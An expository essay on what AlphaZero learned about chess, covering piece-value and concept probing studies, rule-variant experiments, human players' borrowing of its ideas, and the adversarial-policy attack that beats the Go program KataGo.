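A probe can find a concept in AlphaZero's network, but it can't measure how much that concept contributes to the value the network gives a position. To estimate this, McGrath and colleagues tested how well a few human concepts predict that value. If an extra knight typically raises the value about three times as much as an extra pawn, a knight is in effect worth about three pawns to the network.

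### Piece values

Their simplest model only counts pieces. For each position, it subtracts the opponent's pawns from those of the player to move, does the same for the knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and predicts

value ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1, the range of AlphaZero's value. With a made-up weight of 0.2 per pawn, a lead of one pawn gives a value of 0.20, and a queen (nine pawns) gives 0.95. Adding a rook raises the value only to 0.99, because the game is already nearly won.

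McGrath and colleagues fitted the piece weights to the network's values for positions from human games, leaving out positions where both sides had the same pieces. They minimised the average absolute error because squared errors gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They then divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. They repeated this for checkpoints from three training runs, and after 128,000 steps the results were close to the traditional piece values.

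Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had already used the same formula to predict something else, the actual results of games. Their data were 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. The table compares their estimates with the traditional scale and with one that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman proposed in 1999:

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
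| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman | 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

AlphaZero arrived at much the same piece values as people did. Like most strong players, it values a bishop slightly more than a knight. Its value for the rook is a little above the usual range of 4.5 to 5.5 pawns. This may be partly because its games tend to be longer than human ones, so they include more endgames, where rooks are often at their best.

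### Does AlphaZero care less about material?

DeepMind's researchers and several grandmasters had the impression that AlphaZero values material less than people do. The ordinary piece values found in both studies are compatible with this, because they are only ratios to the value of a pawn and don't show how much weight AlphaZero gives material overall. If one program gives a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3, a knight is worth three pawns in both, but the second program will give up either piece for about half as much compensation.

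The piece values are also averages. In "Risky rooks", AlphaZero sacrificed a rook for a knight, a loss of 2.58 pawns by the values from its own games and 2 on the traditional scale. Its own average values therefore make the sacrifice look worse, but it worked because it shut in Black's queen. If one queen in 50 is shut in like this and worth only 2 pawns, while the other 49 are worth 9.14, the average is still 9. A regression on piece counts would give the same answer for a program that values the shut-in queen at 2 and for one that counts every queen as 9.

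The network's activations also suggest that it takes material into account, but differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues report that the difference in piece counts becomes easier to read from the activations with depth, while Stockfish 8's material score, which includes adjustments for the position, is harder to read from the later layers. The network apparently represents who has more pieces but doesn't convert this into an advantage the way Stockfish 8 does.

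Separate piece values for different kinds of position, such as those with a trapped piece or an exposed king, would be stronger evidence. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a shorter account of the study by Tomašev and colleagues, warns that material values may vary with the stage of the game and the type of position, and offers its figures only as a rough guide for new players.

### Material first, king safety later

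McGrath and colleagues also fitted a model with six of Stockfish 8's sub-scores in place of the piece counts. They divided each sub-score by its standard deviation, so a weight measures how much the value changes when that sub-score changes by a typical amount. The weights developed as follows:

| Sub-score | Its weight during training |
| --- | --- |
| Material | Clearly above zero by 2,000 steps, with most of the growth between 10,000 and 30,000 |
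| Space (room behind a side's own pawns) | Clearly different from zero by 2,000 steps, but low throughout |
| King safety, mobility and threats | Clearly different from zero only after 8,000 steps, with substantial growth from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | Tiny at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

Material dominates AlphaZero's evaluation early in training. Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, describes its weight levelling off and then falling while mobility and king safety become more important. ChessBase compares this to how people learn, since beginners mostly count pieces and only later notice other features of a position.

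This is better evidence than the piece values are that a fully trained AlphaZero relies less on material. But the comparison is with earlier versions of AlphaZero, while the experts were comparing it with people and Stockfish. It could rely less on material than it did at 30,000 steps and still rely on it as much as Stockfish does.

The weights also cannot be ranked by size, because they depend on how much each sub-score varies. If material typically varied by two pawns and mobility by 0.3, an engine that added the two scores would get a weight nearly seven times as large for material, even though it counts a pawn's worth of each equally. A fairer comparison would fit the same model to Stockfish 8's own evaluation on the same positions, much as Pálsson and Björnsson did with the two evaluations in Stockfish 14.1.

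The model is also limited because it adds up its terms much as Stockfish 8 does. Matthew Lai explained AlphaZero's style by saying that a neural network can count mobility heavily in a few positions and ignore it in the rest. The model gives mobility a single weight, so it can't confirm or refute his explanation.

### Kramnik on games between checkpoints

Kramnik studied the same period of training by looking at games between checkpoints from a single run. McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play 100 games per pairing and asked him to describe the differences before he saw their other results.

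The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material, so it went into bad exchanges and lost pieces. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the one from 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and 1 loss. He thought these two differed mainly in king safety, because the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks.

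Between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero got better at judging which attacks would work. The newer version sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well, kept the extra material and won. (The published result of this pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games.) So as AlphaZero got stronger, it became better at taking material when the attack against it was unsound, as well as more willing to give up material itself. This fits the idea that its judgement of the compensation for lost material had changed.

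Kramnik independently arrived at the same order as the regression, with material before king safety. He was less sure of his impression that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. A plausible reason for this is that early in training the priors are spread over nearly all the moves, so the search is wide and shallow. Such a search may be deep enough to find a way to win a piece in three moves, but not to see the effect of a weak pawn 20 moves later.

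To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal, and the checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set:

| Newer version against older | Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Sharp | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Quiet | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Sharp | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
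| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Quiet | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The newer version gained slightly more in sharp positions in both pairings. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that. The gap in the first pairing is small enough to be chance. If positional skill came later, we would also expect the quiet openings to show the larger gain at some point, and they don't in either pairing.

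### New rules, new values

AlphaZero's piece values could come from the rules of chess or from something about the program. One way to find out is to change the rules. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch, with the same settings, on ordinary chess and on nine variants that each change one rule. Each version then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, which also supplied the piece values, and 1,000 games at one minute per move:

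| Rules | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first 10 moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
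| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from their second or third row | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Pawns may always move two squares | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
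| Pawns may move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values change most when the rules make pawns more mobile. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and AlphaZero often gives up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess. The knight moves as before, but its value falls because the table gives values in pawns, and the pawns are now stronger. A player used to ordinary chess might well conclude from these games that AlphaZero was careless with its pieces.

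When stalemate counts as a win, the rook's value falls from 5.63 to 4.76 pawns. A likely reason is that stalemate often saves a lone king against a king and pawn. Without that defence, an extra pawn wins more often, so the other pieces are worth less relative to a pawn. Smaller differences in the table may be noise.

The variant in which players may capture their own pieces shows most clearly that material has no value in itself to AlphaZero. It made such captures in about half of its fast games, usually to remove a pawn that was in the way. About 1% of these captures removed its own queen. Tomašev and colleagues describe most of these queen captures as unnecessary moves in positions that were already won. Only the result counts in training, so losing the queen makes no difference if AlphaZero still wins, and some surprising losses of material in its games may have no deep purpose.

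AlphaZero drew more often in all ten versions of chess when it had longer to think, which suggests that perfect play may lead to a draw under any of these rules. Four variants had fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds: the two that let pawns move two squares more often, the one without castling, and the one where stalemate wins. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* gives a probability of at least 99.9% that each of the four is really more decisive than ordinary chess in the fast games, and at least 87% in the slow ones. The comparison assumes that AlphaZero plays all the variants about equally well, which is hard to check because most of them have no other strong players.

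Piece values are also a poor guide to how AlphaZero plays. In *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*, Doggers quotes Kramnik as saying that the principles of chess with sideways pawns remained "somewhat mysterious" even after he had studied AlphaZero's games. Kramnik had values for all the pieces but still couldn't work out what each side should aim for.

### King safety without castling

Without castling, each player needs another way to get the king out of the centre and bring a rook into play. Kramnik's examples include moving the king to f2 and then g1 after the rook has left the corner, and pushing the edge pawn so that the rook can come out behind it.

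AlphaZero's main line after 1.d4 shows how slow this can be. White's king moves to f1 on move 8, the h-pawn reaches h4 on move 10, and the king reaches g2 only on move 18. Black's king is still on e8 after 20 moves. White's king then has five free squares, while a king that has just castled kingside behind unmoved pawns has one. It has more simply because the rules forced it to walk.

The king's need for a safe square also changes the value of ordinary moves. In one game between human players, White developed a knight to f3 on move 4, one of the most natural moves in chess. AlphaZero's preferred line kept f3 free for a pawn, so that the king could later shelter on f2. A few moves later, AlphaZero would have started moving Black's king to g8, but Black pushed a queenside pawn instead and got a worse position.

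According to Kramnik, activity and attack count for more in these games because neither king is easy to protect. That would change what wins games without requiring any change in AlphaZero's goal. The variant that forbids castling only for the first ten moves supports this. AlphaZero chose slower positions and then castled, and White castles in all three main lines that Tomašev and colleagues give. AlphaZero's reputation for leaving the king in the centre doesn't mean that it has little use for castling.

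In *Kramnik And AlphaZero*, Kramnik predicted that far more than half of the games in a human tournament without castling would be decisive. In the first such tournament, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% were. Only 3.2% of AlphaZero's games at one minute per move were decisive. The players in Chennai had little time to think and no experience of these positions, so the figures aren't really comparable. But they suggest that a position can be hard for people to handle and still be a draw for AlphaZero.

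### Would AlphaZero learn the same chess again?

Tomašev told Doggers he had wondered whether people would develop the same chess theory if history started over. Researchers can explore a similar question by retraining AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of human games from the ChessBase database. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, which can be expressed as an equivalent number of equally popular moves. AlphaZero starts with all 20 possible moves about equally likely, and after a million training steps its prior is as varied as a choice among about seven. Human openings became more varied over time. In the earliest recorded games almost everyone opened with 1.e4, so the variety was equivalent to 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 3.7, as 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 had become popular.

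The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The earliest period of human play, from 1400 to 1800, has only 135 games, and the players already knew something about chess, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its first random moves. AlphaZero's final prior also gives some probability to weak moves because it is trained to imitate games that contain deliberate randomness. McGrath and colleagues give the same warning about its late preference for 1.d4.

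AlphaZero learned the main openings very quickly, shortly after it learned the value of the pieces. That order makes sense, because a player has to know what a pawn is worth to tell a good opening from a bad one. AlphaZero adopted 1.e4 as a sensible move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. After 1.e4 e5 it took up both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4 almost at once.

The split between training runs over the Berlin Defence arises in the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). These are the priors for Black's next move after a million steps in the four runs:

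| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (the Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

People were slow to trust the Berlin. Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s evaluated the resulting endgame as about a pawn better for White. He believed that Black's only real problems were losing the right to castle and having difficulty connecting the rooks. He also thought the defence was a good choice against Kasparov's style. Many players now consider the two main replies equally good. The four runs support that view, since each reply became the preferred choice in two of them.

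It is odd that each network so strongly prefers one of two equal moves, but AlphaZero's training may exaggerate small differences. Suppose both replies start with a prior of 50%, and the network happens to score one of them 0.01 higher. By Grill and colleagues' formula, a search of 800 simulations should give that move about 56% of the visits. If the network learns these shares as its new priors and the score difference persists, the move will reach about 90% after ten rounds. A small chance difference early in training could therefore determine which move the network prefers, and a prior of 90% would be weak evidence of how much better that move is.

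The preference for the Berlin also depends on the rules. White's main reply to it is to castle, so without castling that line disappears. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero's prior over the ten moves by each side that follow 1.e4 is as spread out as a choice among 20 billion equally likely continuations. Without castling, the number is 810 billion, about 40 times as many.

ChessBase's conclusion that there is no "unique" good chess player is true of openings, but the broader measurements were much more stable. McGrath and colleagues estimated piece values in three training runs and got similar results each time, and a second run learned the human concepts in much the same way as the first. AlphaZero therefore seems to learn about material, mobility and king safety because of how chess works, while its choice between equally good plans may be partly luck. The habits that Sadler and Regan describe,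 such as advancing the rook's pawn, could have either cause. Having several retrained networks play the same test positions would help to tell which.

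## Have players learned anything new from it?

When DeepMind published AlphaZero's first ten games in December 2017, chess players could do little except analyse them with Stockfish. They got much more material in January 2019, when *Game Changer* came out during a tournament in Wijk aan Zee where much of the world elite was playing. That June, Magnus Carlsen told a press conference in Stavanger that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

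A player can change style by copying moves or by trusting familiar ideas more, neither of which requires learning an idea that is new to chess. Carlsen's 2019 games contain clear examples of both.

### Carlsen and the rook's pawn

Nielsen calls Carlsen's game against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger a textbook example of AlphaZero's way of attacking. Carlsen, playing White, met the Grünfeld Defence with 7.Be3, AlphaZero's favourite move there. He castled on move 11 and let Black's queen take the pawn on a2. While the queen was returning to a5, he started pushing his h-pawn, which went to h4, h5 and h6 on moves 13 to 15. Black's bishop retreated from g7 to h8, and Carlsen played 16.e5.

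The bishop on h8 then had no safe move. White's pawn on h6 covered g7, the pawn on e5 covered f6, and taking on e5 would have lost the bishop for two pawns. Black usually frees such a bishop by advancing the f-pawn, but this opens the diagonal from a2 to Black's king, and Nielsen points out that White can often reply with a deadly check. The bishop did stop a quick checkmate on g7, so White planned a slower attack, starting with the f-pawn. Mamedyarov escaped with a draw.

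Two months earlier, in Shamkir, the same two players had met, and Mamedyarov, again playing Black, could have pushed his pawn from h4 to h3. He kept it on h4, built up pressure along the h-file and drew. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero would probably have pushed the pawn on move 20, although Stockfish at first rates the move poorly and later rates the position as exactly equal. Nobody mentioned the push in the live commentary or at the press conference, and Nielsen concludes that the idea had not yet caught on.

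Carlsen knew before AlphaZero that a rook's pawn can cramp a king. He had pushed his own to h5 against the Grünfeld in 2007, in one of the human games that Sadler and Regan reprint. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* also says that the idea is not new, but that engines with neural networks rate it much more highly than older engines did. AlphaZero probably raised Carlsen's opinion of the plan, which gave him the confidence to sacrifice a pawn for it against one of the best players in the world.

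Carlsen's game against Maxim Matlakov on the Isle of Man, which began with the Anti-Moscow Gambit, is better evidence of direct borrowing. Nielsen had helped Viswanathan Anand prepare for the 2007 world championship, when the gambit was very popular, and he recalls that White then pushed the h-pawn later or not at all. AlphaZero and Carlsen both pushed it on move 9. If Matlakov had retreated his queen to d8 instead of e7 on move 13, the game could have reached a position from one of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish.

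Carlsen also followed AlphaZero's plan after the two games diverged. He allowed Black a protected passed pawn on c3, as AlphaZero had done, and kept building up his position. On move 21 he had the right plan but played the wrong move, according to Nielsen, and Black was objectively fine for a while. Matlakov, short of time, then erred and lost in 80 moves. Carlsen had learned the opening and the general approach, but he did not match the exact calculation that made them work for AlphaZero.

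### How much credit does AlphaZero deserve?

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta claim to have causal evidence that Carlsen learned new ideas from AlphaZero. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), describes AlphaZero's arrival as an "exogenous shock", an event the players did not cause. Comparing play before and after such an event can reveal its effect if nothing else important changed at the same time.

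Carlsen may have learned some of "AlphaZero's" ideas from Leela or from another person. Leela became available in 2018 and, unlike AlphaZero, could analyse any position a player gave it. Carlsen was also working with new ideas from Dubov. His specific opening moves are easier to trace than the general change in his style, because Sadler and Regan's book printed them before he played them.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who discusses the abstract on Marginal Revolution, doubts that the ideas have made much difference. He lists only four: the h-pawn advance is better than people thought, the pawn is worth more on h6 than they thought, a queen sometimes belongs in the corner on a1, and openings from the early twentieth century such as the Queen's Gambit are very good. He guesses that chess has improved far more because the internet helps find talented players and gives them more practice. He offers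 no measurements to support this, but a famous idea may still add little to players' strength.

Cowen also doubts that AlphaZero explains Carlsen's results in 2019, when Carlsen did not lose a game. The timing supports this doubt, because Carlsen's unbeaten run of 125 games in elite tournaments (42 wins and 83 draws) began in July 2018, when only the first ten AlphaZero games were public.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared Carlsen's moves with those of a modern Stockfish. He had changed how he played, but his accuracy in 2018 and 2019, while among the best of his career, was slightly below his peak around 2012 and 2013.

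### Searching for concepts without names

Carlsen learned from games that people had already interpreted, so he mostly learned ideas that had names. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes how Schut and colleagues from Oxford and DeepMind tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that people do not have, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a list of weights on the network's activations, as in a linear probe. A probe needs labelled positions, but nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so they used information from AlphaZero's search instead of labels.

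They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, so it is more likely to be advanced. For each position, they ran the search and took the line it rated best, along with some lines it had explored and rejected. They ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between those might have been arbitrary.

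Suppose AlphaZero chose its line because the line increases some quantity, such as the activity of its pieces. That quantity should then be higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. If z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations after *t* moves of the two lines, the task is to find the weights *v* that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

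where T is the length of the line. As with the penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes, minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero. (Weights of zero throughout would satisfy these inequalities as written, so in practice the left side has to be larger by some margin.) If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false solutions where a solver could get stuck.

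For example, suppose a network has three activations and there are two pairs of positions. Subtracting the activations in the worse line from those in the better line gives (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) for the first pair and (0.5, −0.3, 0.4) for the second. With a required margin of 1, the answer is v = (2, 0, 0). The concept uses only the first activation because only that one is higher in the better line in both pairs.

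The real layers are much larger. Schut and colleagues searched two of them, the network's last main block and a layer that leads to the priors. The first has 16,384 activations, so an enormous number of vectors are consistent with a few lines of play. Many of the vectors they found fit only the position they came from, and others represent ideas that people already have.

They chose these layers after comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In each layer, they counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the main block, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. In the policy layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw inputs, they were nearly equal, at 728 and 730.

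Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. The evidence is rather indirect, because the network was trained on AlphaZero's games and may represent positions like those in more detail. The extra directions also may not help it play chess.

### Filtering the candidates

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. These examples, called prototypes, were other positions where the concept's weights separated the chosen line from a rejected one. For the student, the researchers used the latest checkpoint that agreed with the full network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the full network's priors on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

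After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students matched the full network's moves as often as a checkpoint that had trained by self-play for another 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, improved much less.

However, the students that had studied a concept also did better on the random positions than students that had trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, so the improvement need not come from one specific idea. The students in the published examples were also weak players. They had trained for 16,000 steps, and AlphaZero at that stage lost every game to its version from 32,000 steps. An idea that helps such a player could still be obvious to a grandmaster.

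The novelty filter was meant to deal with that. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of main directions in human games. The novelty score is

error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

so a positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. They required a positive score however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

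This score measures what appears in human games, which can differ from what players know. A grandmaster may understand a queen sacrifice but never get the chance to play it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues do not say which results are whose.

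Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. In the first round, they chose a move and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. In the last round, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last round, and players weren't told which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

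| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because they divided the one extra correct answer by 16.)

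All four players improved, and together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Nearly half of the additional correct answers came from the first player, who had solved none at first. The other three went from 33% to 49%, but with about 40 puzzles in each round, that difference could easily be luck.

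Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

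### A bishop move that costs a tempo

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black can attack the bishop at once with 9...h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway, so White seems only to have given Black a free pawn move.

The point of the detour appears in a line where White gives up the queen:

9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 0-0 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

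White gives up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine pawns' worth of material for seven. White has no quick checkmate and just continues to develop. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White plays the quiet move 21.Qd2 and, in AlphaZero's main line, sacrifices a pawn on b4 five moves later, in front of White's own king on b1. The grandmaster missed this one too, and after seeing AlphaZero's lines called the first move useful but the b4 idea "not natural". The grandmaster's score for the concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

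Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two puzzles isn't clear from a human point of view. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, which would fit many good moves. They also mapped its links to named concepts, including gaining space and recapturing material. A concept could be real without a name, but then the only evidence that the player learned it is the score on a few puzzles.

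### What did the grandmasters learn?

The article on Lichess offers a simpler explanation, that the players may have known the concept but missed these moves because they couldn't calculate as well as AlphaZero. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea, and a grandmaster might well consider 9.Bg5. But choosing it requires seeing a queen sacrifice several moves later and judging that a pawn on h6 makes the sacrifice work. Letting players check their lines with an engine during the first round could test this explanation. If they then found most of AlphaZero's moves, calculation was the main obstacle.

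This explanation fits the low scores before the study phase better than the improvement after it, because a dozen puzzles don't improve anyone's calculation much. The improvement could instead come from practice with this type of test. Someone who has just seen AlphaZero repeatedly reject the natural move will be more suspicious of natural moves in the next round. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to the effect because they routinely look for hidden ideas. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well because he had worked on it with DeepMind.

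A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two rounds would help settle the question. If the control group improved just as much, the players had learned to predict AlphaZero in general, but if it improved less, the specific concepts mattered. Schut and colleagues used a similar control for the student networks but not for the human players. This was reasonable with only four participants, each working on different concepts, and they call the result a proof of concept that needs a larger study. They add that some puzzles may have been harder than others and that the players had limited time to absorb the ideas.

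Even a perfect score would show only that a grandmaster can predict AlphaZero's moves. Large collections of games are better suited to testing whether that leads to better play over the board.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The clearest evidence comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program and 58 billion simulated game patterns to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the alternatives. They judged a player's move to be better the closer its estimated chance of winning was to that of the program's move.

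According to *AI makes humans better*, a post on a Go forum about the study, decision quality had declined in some earlier years but began to rise after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. From 2018 to 2021, the researchers' index rose by an average of 0.7 a year. The share of games with a new strategy also increased, from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018.

Some of this is copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. In Shin's analysis, a memorised move counts as a good decision whether or not the player understands it, and it may also count as new if no person had played it before. But Shin and colleagues found that people also came up with good moves of their own. They write only that superhuman programs "may have improved" human decisions.

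Two other studies summarised by Bilalić and colleagues make a causal link more likely. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

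In the other study, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. If professionals had improved for some unrelated reason, such as better coaching before 2017, the soldiers should have improved somewhat too. But military service may also have left them less time to practise, so access to the program was probably not the only difference.

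These players used programs that other people had built with methods similar to AlphaZero's, rather than learning from AlphaZero directly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that such programs are now ubiquitous in serious study, for teaching and for reviewing games.

### No similar jump in chess

Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in chess and did not find it. For every year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared more than 11.6 million moves that these players and their opponents made in tournament games with the choices of Stockfish 16. They left out fast games, the first ten moves of every game and everything after move 60.

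They then tested for sudden changes in the quality of play. The juniors showed a clear jump around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The best players overall mostly improved gradually, and Bilalić and colleagues found no jump for them after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of shorter time limits and the pandemic, when many players competed from home. The seniors started to improve in the mid-2010s, before the new engines were available.

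The contrast with Go probably comes from how strong earlier programs were in each game. Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go program was rated at about 2000, while the best people were close to 4000, so professionals had little to learn from programs until one suddenly overtook them. In chess, engines had passed the best players by the mid-2000s. Grandmasters had therefore been training with superhuman programs for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared, and could learn from it only what they hadn't already learned from Stockfish and other engines.

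The method may also miss some of what players learned. It leaves out the first ten moves, so it excludes new opening moves such as Carlsen's 9.h4 against Matlakov, although it would still count the h-pawn's advance against Mamedyarov. A player who starts aiming for more complicated positions may make more mistakes by Stockfish's standards and still get better results, because the opponent makes even more. A player's style can therefore change while the accuracy score stays the same.

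## Where does the learned evaluation go wrong?

Programs with AlphaZero's design make some errors that a beginner would avoid, and the clearest examples come from Go. Chess players, however, now rarely question an engine's choice. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, reports that players used to doubt engines in closed or strategic positions, but that this doubt almost disappeared once neural-network engines became freely available. Players began to treat the recommended move as the best one and concentrated on understanding it. Kasparov went further and wrote that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth.

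### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually one with 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and chooses moves with MCTS. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker learned, and the attacker's search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

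| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations. The attacker is a poor Go player that ended up with a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo only because it exploits a specific weakness.

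One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and copied its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

### Stones in a ring

The attacker first sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. But its value estimate typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

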